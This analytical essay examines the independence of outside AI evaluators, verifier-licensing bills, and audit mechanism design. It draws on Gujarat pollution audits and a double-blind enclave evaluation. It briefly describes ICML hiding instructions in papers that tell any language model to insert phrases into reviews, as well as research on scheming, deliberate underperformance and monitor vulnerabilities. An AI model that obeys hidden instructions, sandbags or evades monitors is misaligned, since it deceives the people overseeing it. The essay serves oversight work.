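On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically cited the unilateral pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according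 to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Irving. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and several others who run technology companies. Such a broad group is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who want a pause. But Verdon and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, who also signed, are unlikely to agree on a remedy, so the list of signatories is poor evidence for any particular one. The statement doesn't ask Anthropic to stop unilaterally.

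Anthropic has mostly responded by repeating its strategy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. That doesn't answer the complaint about the pause commitments, although Amodei had earlier defended dropping them as necessary for flexibility. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If they are right, Anthropic's leading position is itself the main danger, and the company would have to improve its rivals' behaviour a great deal by example to make up for it.

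Häggström objects that the example is too small, because he thinks a 14-day wait barely slows Anthropic. A rival that copied it in full would give up equally little, so even if every rival adopted the practice, the world would gain only a few weeks.

The AI Futures Project doubts that any American company's example could be enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes an early American pause, which is similar to Irving's conditional pause except that a country moves first. The United States would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then as slowly as it could without losing.

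In the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

### Evidence that would tell the games apart

Public agreement is weak evidence of an assurance game. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published his September essay. A company in an assurance game would agree because it wants to slow down together with its rivals, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also agree, since it gains if its rivals believe the promise and slow down.

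What rivals do after one company has acted is more informative, and the record so far is mixed:

- **Outside evaluators.** OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, but gave its evaluators narrower access. Letting evaluators in costs a company little speed, so both games would predict some copying.
- **The promise to pause.** Gallagher considered Anthropic's old commitment the strongest of any frontier company, which implies that no rival had matched it. This fits a prisoner's dilemma somewhat better. But Anthropic never actually paused under it, so its rivals had only a promise to respond to.
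- **The 14-day wait.** Anthropic announced it at the end of November 2026, too recently for a lack of imitators to mean much.

The most useful test would be for a company to pause long enough to hurt its competitive position, announcing the start date and exactly what work has stopped. No company has tried this yet. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the work had stopped, and ideally evaluators at other companies could check whether those companies had paused too. If rivals matched a two-month pause, that would be strong evidence of an assurance game. If they hired more staff and started training runs earlier, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that did neither might just be waiting for a law.

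Companies' beliefs about the danger also matter, because the two tables differ only in the chance of catastrophe. With an 80–20 split, a company does better by racing against a slower rival only if the chance of catastrophe with one company racing is below about 44%. With a 60–40 split, the threshold falls to 25%. Companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma either because they think the risk is low or because they expect the winner to take nearly everything.

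The two companies may also disagree about whose victory would be dangerous. A developer might put the risk at 60% if its rival wins but only 10% if it wins itself, because it trusts its own safety team. It would then expect 72 points from racing alone and would never choose to slow down. If its rival reasoned the same way, both would race, even though each thought the other might well destroy the world. Credible outside assessments could help by giving both companies the same estimate of how dangerous each one's models are.

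## Do outside evaluators and researchers meet the standards they set?

Rivals will believe an outside assessment only if they trust the assessor. Anthropic, Apollo Research and a forum of evaluators have each published conditions that a trustworthy assessor should meet. METR, Apollo and Accenture, which are now working inside AI companies or preparing to, each fail to meet at least one of them.

Anthropic published its conditions for outside evaluators in October 2026. It wants evaluators who are experts in testing frontier models and understand how such tests can mislead. It also wants them to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These evaluators would share evidence and reasoned conclusions about matters that Anthropic can't publish in full.

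Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result and any work that would misrepresent Apollo's findings. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of that company.

The strictest list is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its terms, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator, pay it according to its findings, or have other significant business with it. Evaluators must keep full editorial control, and must disclose and mitigate any other conflicts of interest.

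### Accenture, a customer and an evaluator

On September 18, 2026, the day the forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

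Accenture fails the forum's test on almost any reading. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture already has the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer.

It is harder to say whether Accenture fails Anthropic's own conditions. Accenture is so large that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's fees. But its programmers rely on Claude Code, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in the same October announcement that set out the conditions, so it presumably thinks Accenture meets them.

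Anthropic said openly that it was paying for the evaluation because no pooled fund or government funding existed yet, and that the money should eventually come from one of those sources. That change would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still be a large customer of Anthropic.

The rule against holding equity also became harder to check in November, when Anthropic went public. Any Accenture employee can now buy Anthropic shares, so the rule needs to specify whether it applies to the firm, the people doing the evaluation, or all employees.

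### METR's money and friends

METR does much better on financial independence. It says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI office. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time it would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier company's employees.

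However, METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell use of their models. It uses a significant quantity of them for evaluations, research and engineering.

The harshest critic of METR's independence is a newsletter writer, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, whose answer is no. Gyges was responding to Amodei's essay, which named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared the role to a bank supervisor's. The argument has four main parts:

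- **Social ties.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.
- **Money.** Free tokens are worth cash, perhaps millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
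- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Authority.** A bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank can't send one away. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The point about authority is the most serious, because better rules on friendship or funding would not give METR any power to stay inside a company that wanted it gone. Gyges is right that this makes the banking comparison misleading, but also calls it a "malicious lie", which requires knowing Amodei's intentions.

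The argument about money is weaker. Gyges suspects that RAND's funders expected the grant to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. METR also has many other donors, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. The accountant's standard helps METR here too, because METR won't take a fee, whereas companies normally pay the accountants who audit them.

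Gyges also guesses that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. METR lists 27 technical staff, so the guess may be too low, but even 27 people can't watch everything at Anthropic.

METR helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks and now reviews how companies apply it. Gyges doesn't press this conflict, but it may matter more. Auditors generally may not audit accounts they helped prepare, because they would be checking their own work. The parallel is loose, since METR didn't choose Anthropic's thresholds, but an evaluator that hadn't helped develop the idea might be quicker to conclude that safety frameworks don't work.

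### Is there anyone better?

METR's defenders can reply that very few people have the skills for this work, and that many of them have worked, studied or lived alongside the staff of AI companies. An accounting firm with no such ties might have missed the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. In October 2026 METR published a report on a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the company's monitors and again found new vulnerabilities. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's risk reports, which is better evidence of independence than a policy on conflicts of interest.

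But the shortage of skill may be less severe than this reply assumes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that outside oversight doesn't lack technical talent. They say METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise. They are arguing for a bill that would create a market for such work, so they have a reason to be optimistic. An ordinary audit firm can check whether a company followed its procedures, but it would probably struggle to tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

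Nobody is fully qualified to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, points out that there are no settled methods for doing so and calls the science "nascent". She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify.

The second half of the defence is that METR discloses its ties. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, and even Gyges praises METR's candour. But it doesn't remove the ties, just as an accountant can't make a forbidden relationship acceptable by disclosing it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and would put METR through roughly the kind of scrutiny it applies to others.

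No embedded evaluator can fully meet Anthropic's condition about operational dependence. An evaluator can't study an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so every evaluator depends on the company's goodwill until a law guarantees access.

### What METR leaves out

Cotra also proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. This would also let people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only a general verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well or went easy on the company.

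METR has had mixed success in meeting its own standards. Cotra thinks its August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident came fairly close, although it published its methods without the prompts or code. METR fell much further short in November, when Anthropic heavily redacted its study of how AI was speeding up the company's research. METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists might have disagreed with METR.

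METR reduced the damage from Anthropic's redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR broke no promise, because Anthropic made the redactions, but it did agree to terms that allowed them.

METR made more of its own choices in its spring assessment of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But it also lists several concessions:

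- Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- Companies could redact their own non-public information, and METR pointed this out only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
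- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR says openly that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgements. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to defend, because they would be very useful to members of the public who want to know which company is most careless. METR stands by its conclusions but admitted that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

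METR has played down its role before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, explained that METR's work with companies had been informal and that it did not yet have the access and formal agreements that proper third-party evaluation needs. This modesty makes it less likely that METR is knowingly lending its name to a sham, but companies can still describe METR's work more generously than METR does.

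On August 31, 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. It had no legal duty to report either incident, while SB 53 requires developers to report much more serious ones. METR is an attractive target because it holds the secrets of several rival companies, and it would be reasonable to expect it to meet a reporting deadline too.

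### Apollo's fees and products

Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better way to fund evaluation. It refuses separate grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

A fee fixed in advance gives Apollo no direct reward for a favourable finding, so it satisfies Apollo's own rule and the forum's. It could still break Anthropic's rule on financial dependence if one developer supplied a large share of Apollo's income. Even if none did, an evaluator that hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften criticism in its first report. METR's method avoids this but makes METR reliant on donors, who have their own interests.

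Apollo also advertises a product called Watcher. If a developer it was evaluating bought Watcher in any quantity, Apollo would have other commercial business with that developer, which the forum's letter rules out. Apollo's published norms cover grants, investments and staff with financial interests, but don't mention sales of its own products.

Apollo Research has accepted less access than it asks for. In September 2026, it argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access, too few resources or too little influence on decisions. Apollo nevertheless agreed to OpenAI's much more restricted pilot in November.

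The pilot isn't yet meaningful external testing by Apollo Research's own standard. Apollo seems aware of this, because it calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation and insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Accepting a limited pilot may be the best way to get a fuller one later. Doing so also lets OpenAI point to Apollo's presence in the meantime.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI, including on tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. That experience makes Apollo better at evaluating models, but it also means Apollo may have to judge models shaped by methods it helped to test.

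### Letting developers choose

Apollo and METR work under private agreements, but several lawmakers want to require outside verification by law. In the usual version, the state sets a level of safety and licenses private "independent verification organisations", which compete to certify that developers meet it. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Fathom, a nonprofit run by her co-author Andrew Freedman, has drafted model legislation for a related version.

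The FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. The case for using private verifiers is that they understand frontier models better than a government agency does and can update their standards faster. Freedman and Hadfield add that the verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, which is a much more demanding question than whether the company followed it.

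The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, objects to how verifiers would be hired under such plans. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the institute republished, points out that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. If two licensed verifiers bid for the same work and one is known for asking developers to delay their releases, a developer racing its competitors will probably hire the other. The stricter firm must then relax its standards or lose business, even if nobody ever pays for a particular verdict.

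Licensing offers some protection, since the government can revoke a careless verifier's licence. But the government would first have to notice the carelessness, and the reason for using private verifiers was that officials understand the technology less well. Reporting to federal overseers would help only if some of them were expert enough to challenge the reports.

Freedman and Hadfield compare the present system to letting AI companies grade their own homework. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would assess each company, but the company would still choose and pay the verifier. This is an improvement on self-assessment and on Anthropic's draft bill, which would have let evaluators certify themselves. It still fails the symmetry test unless the licensing agency can catch a verifier that wants to please its clients.

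States are trying milder versions. Connecticut's pilot allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session. A lax verifier does more harm under a law like SB 813, because accident victims may lose the right to sue as well as the protection of a proper audit.

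The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a strong reason to inspect carefully and to charge reckless developers more. This is a better incentive than the verifier's, at least for accidents that an insurer could afford. The incentive is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and if humans went extinct, no claims would be paid.

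Freedman and Hadfield think insurers can't yet enter this market because they have no trusted outside assessments to base prices on. If so, insurance can't simply replace verification. But an insurer could choose the verifier instead of the developer doing so.

### Researchers who set standards for research

Academic researchers have had more practice than AI evaluators at writing rules for one another. One of their main rules is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to search the results for an impressive finding and then falsely claim to have predicted it.

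In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Many well-known results in psychology had failed when other scientists repeated the experiments. Four laboratories therefore looked for new effects using preregistration, large samples and open methods, and then repeated one another's studies. The repeats found the expected effect 86% of the time, and the paper presented this as evidence that these practices work.

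The paper also stated that its analyses were preregistered. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked the project's public records and found that the laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments but not the overall comparison behind the paper's main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors also raised concerns that the authors had misstated the project's original purpose, chosen some measures and analyses after seeing data, and reported the results incompletely.

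All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration, but they rejected the editors' other concerns. Their concession shows that they did not comply with the rule they were promoting. The rule itself worked fairly well, since critics could find the error only because the project had left dated public records.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has a similar gap. It is precise about ownership and commercial contracts, which are mostly a problem for large firms such as Accenture, but it covers the ties more typical of specialist nonprofits, such as friendships, shared offices and free tokens, only with a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. Protzko and colleagues were likewise careful about each experiment but not about their own role in combining them. These gaps may not be deliberate, since people who write a standard are usually thinking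 of someone else's misconduct.

In 2026, machine-learning researchers tested more directly whether they followed one of their own rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, let some of the researchers who reviewed each other's papers use AI for limited help, while others agreed not to use it at all. The organisers hid instructions from human readers in the papers' files, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would submit both phrases without noticing.

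The organisers caught 795 reviews this way, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. They rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap missed anyone who removed the phrases or used a model that ignored the instructions. Finding both phrases in a review was still much stronger evidence than an AI-text detector provides, because a person would almost never write both by chance.

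The conference had earlier told authors that hiding instructions in a paper to win a favourable AI review was misconduct. Its organisers used the same technique for a better purpose and explained it publicly afterwards. But if the rule against hidden instructions is meant only for authors, it should say so, and should specify who else may hide them and when they must disclose it.

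## Who checks the last checker?

The conference's organisers checked its reviewers, but the organisers could also make mistakes, and so could anyone who checked them. If every overseer needs an overseer, the chain never ends. AI oversight has the same problem. An evaluator checks a developer, an agency may license the evaluator, and legislators may question the agency. Any real chain has to stop, apparently with a checker whom everyone else must simply trust.

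The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) noted that having each guard watch several others may not help, because the guards can run out of capacity. But he also observed that people enforce many rules fairly well, so the chain of guards must be able to end.

### Guards with a reason to enforce

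Hurwicz worked on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. He disagreed with economists who treat a rule as self-enforcing if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, because they consider only legal moves. An auditor's best legal option may be to run the required tests, but the auditor may gain more by inventing the results, so someone or something has to make cheating less attractive than complying.

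The last checker can sometimes be a device. Hurwicz's example is a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. It can also be an honest guard with enough power or respect to influence the others. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. A plan that depends on intervenors fails the symmetry test, because it assumes that the last checker is better than everyone else.

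His other solutions rely only on self-interest. In one, inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office, and voters can remove them because they want the protection that honest inspectors would give. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors, so another layer of supervision would have meant one more person to pay. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

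Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. The first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle has no last guard, so the regress disappears. But Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard is enough to keep that guard honest. The circle protects much better against one thief than against a conspiracy, because if all three guards agree to split the treasure, each has a good reason to stay quiet about the others.

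Government AI institutes could check one another in a circle by repeating parts of one another's evaluations. Several already belong to a network that writes guidance on testing. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of the network's posts, advises evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. The circle would fail if every government wanted the same lenient answer, perhaps to attract investment from the same companies.

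Voters are a weaker check on AI evaluators than on a corrupt local official, because they rarely see the evidence. New York, for instance, exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, so voters might first hear of a careless office after an accident. Rival developers would understand the evidence better and would be glad to expose a lenient report on a competitor, but they may use the same evaluator. The insurer that AI Frontiers proposed would have a more dependable motive, because its own money would be at risk.

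None of these arrangements works if too few people want the rule. Hurwicz's example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which he says the authorities never effectively enforced.

### Paying the monitor to find a planted fault

A checker may also be lazy rather than corrupt. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) is about how to motivate someone whose work nobody else can see. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip counting. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can invent one, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he can always report that the till is correct.

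Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Rahman's general version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally asks him in secret to shirk. Robinson gets paid only if his report matches the secret instruction. When Friday is asked to work, he gets paid only if Robinson confirms that he did.

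Suppose a day of idleness is worth $100 to Robinson. Over ten days, the owner asks Friday to work on eight and shirk on two. Robinson gets $250 for correctly reporting work, $1,000 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report.

| What Robinson does for ten days | Pay | Value of idleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches Friday and reports the truth | 8 × $250 + 2 × $1,000 = $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
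| Idles and always reports work | 8 × $250 = $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Idles and always reports shirking | 2 × $1,000 = $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

An idle Robinson ends up $1,000 worse off. Mixing his guesses doesn't help, because either guess earns him an average of $200 a day.

If the owner halved both payments, watching and idling would each be worth $2,000 to Robinson, and he would have no reason to prefer watching. Paying the same amount for every correct report can also fail. At $400 each, Robinson would make $4,000 by watching, but $4,200 by idling and always reporting that Friday worked. The owner has to pay more for the rarer report, and the payment has to grow as that report becomes rarer. If Friday shirked on only one day in a hundred, the owner would have to offer $20,000 for catching him to keep the same incentive.

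The owner also loses some of Friday's work to planted shirking. Rahman suggests a less wasteful signal, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks.

Rahman's answer to the regress depends on whether the monitor's shortcuts affect the reports. If a shortcut would change what the monitor reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation and make the shortcut unprofitable. If the monitor would report the same thing with or without the shortcut, whatever the worker did, the shortcut catches shirking as well as proper monitoring does, and nobody needs to prevent it.

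That leaves the owner, who might lie about the secret instruction to avoid paying Robinson. Rahman first assumes that the instruction can be verified afterwards. He then describes a version with a second worker, where all payments are between Robinson and the two workers. The owner neither gains nor loses money, and so has no financial reason to lie. An AI regulator in the owner's position might still have a political reason, such as wanting to avoid a scandal about a company it had approved.

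The scheme breaks down if Friday and Robinson collude. If Friday tells Robinson his instruction each morning, Robinson can idle for all ten days, submit ten correct reports and end up with $5,000 instead of $4,000. Friday can shirk on days he should work, because Robinson will report that he worked. Rahman found payments that remove Friday's reason to share his instruction for free, but with only one worker, they can't stop Robinson from paying him for it.

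Covert tests of this kind are common. American government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who handed them in.

In AI auditing, the planted fault could be a model with a known defect. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a game in which one of its teams trained five models, some to underperform deliberately on tests and others as decoys. A second team then tried to detect the underperformers. An agency that licenses evaluators could secretly add similar models to those they audit and base licence renewals on what they find.

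The agency should build these models itself. If it asked a developer to plant the defect, the developer would be in Friday's position and could warn the evaluator. Both might want that warning, since the developer wants its real faults to go unreported and the evaluator wants another contract. Evaluators embedded in a company would be harder to test this way because they know whose model they are examining. The agency might have to persuade a few employees to plant a fault without telling their managers.

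### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have tested a version of these ideas on factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

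Gujarat already had safeguards that looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. This is a warning for proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, which would license AI verifiers but let developers choose them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

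- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

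Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For one air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that to roughly 5%.

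Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the researchers assigned and paid them. This is good evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the experiment had not simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

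The pattern makes sense because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water in the year before the study. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts support one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still win business by being lenient without random assignment.

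Nobody in the experiment systematically checked the colleges. The checking stopped with them because they never audited these plants for a living and so had no client to please. Careless work by the colleges would have added errors to their readings, but it would not easily explain why the auditors' figures bunched just below the limit while the colleges' did not.

### What a second checker could repeat in AI

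Illinois is about to adopt a system like Gujarat's old one. From 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission yearly independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested that the industry pool its money for audits, or that "auditees can pay but not select". Either change would move AI auditing closer to the Gujarat experiment.

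Assigning auditors at random would be less effective in AI. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the study, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for hidden goals. Even so, choosing at random among five evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

National AI institutes are the obvious candidates to repeat the tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that such bodies certify or accredit outside evaluators. But certification alone did little for Gujarat, so an institute would also need the power to take its own measurements. How much it could repeat depends on the kind of finding:

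| Finding in an AI audit | Could a second checker repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of questions | Yes, if the developer keeps the exact version of the model |
| Whether safeguards block a known attack | Yes, but only on the version the first evaluator tested, since the developer may have fixed the flaw |
| Share of code changes that a person reviewed | Yes, by drawing a new sample, if the records are complete |
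| How a model behaved partway through training | Only if the developer saved versions from that stage |
| That a model is not hiding its goals | Only in part, since experts have no settled method and may disagree about the same evidence |

Versions of the model saved during training would be especially valuable. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that scheming may appear midway through training and disappear from view before the final version. Anyone who only repeated a test of the finished model would then miss it.

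A second checker also needs to know what the first one did. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, what methods it used, what access and resources were available, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Methods and access matter most for a repeat test, because a different result might mean only that the second checker had a different version of the model.

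Planted faults may be more necessary in AI than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues note that repeat readings worked in place of Rahman's secret instruction because pollution varies somewhat at random, so an idle auditor could not easily guess the right figure. An idle AI evaluator could often guess quite well by copying the developer's published score.

### A test that neither side had to hand over

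An evaluator and a developer may each have secrets to protect. If the evaluator sends its test questions to the developer's servers, the developer could keep them and train a later model on the answers. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the evaluator could leak them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that evaluators previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log their questions.

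In August 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind reported a test that replaced part of this trust with hardware. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Each side submitted its code and encrypted material, and the test ran only after both had approved it. The hardware produced a signed record of which code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Much like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, the device did some of a guard's work.

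The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the test, contrasts it with a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute. That trial used only public material, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

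AVERI had less to take on trust about its questions, and Google had less to take on trust about its weights. But MINT Research's account of the technical report identifies several things that the pilot did not verify:

- **All of the code.** The design allows each side to hide trade secrets in its code, provided that the hidden parts can use only approved functions with no access to the network. Google's model still contained proprietary parts that nobody could check in this way. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
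- **The enclave, independently of Google.** Google's own services sign and verify the record of what is running. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm that it matches the published design. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google not to have tampered with the evidence that Google couldn't look.
- **The result.** AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The public learned that the method could run but not how the model had done.

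The test was also small. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and ran on a single chip, whereas the most capable models need many. Encryption probably won't be the main difficulty in larger tests, since the technical report says that it added less than 5% to the computing and that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

Google and the public could not learn from the enclave whether AVERI graded the answers carefully, so Rahman's problem of the idle monitor remains. AVERI took no payment for the test that might have given it a direct reason to please Google, though it accepts free model use from Google DeepMind and other developers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute later evaluated the same model, but it used its own questions and so did not repeat AVERI's test.

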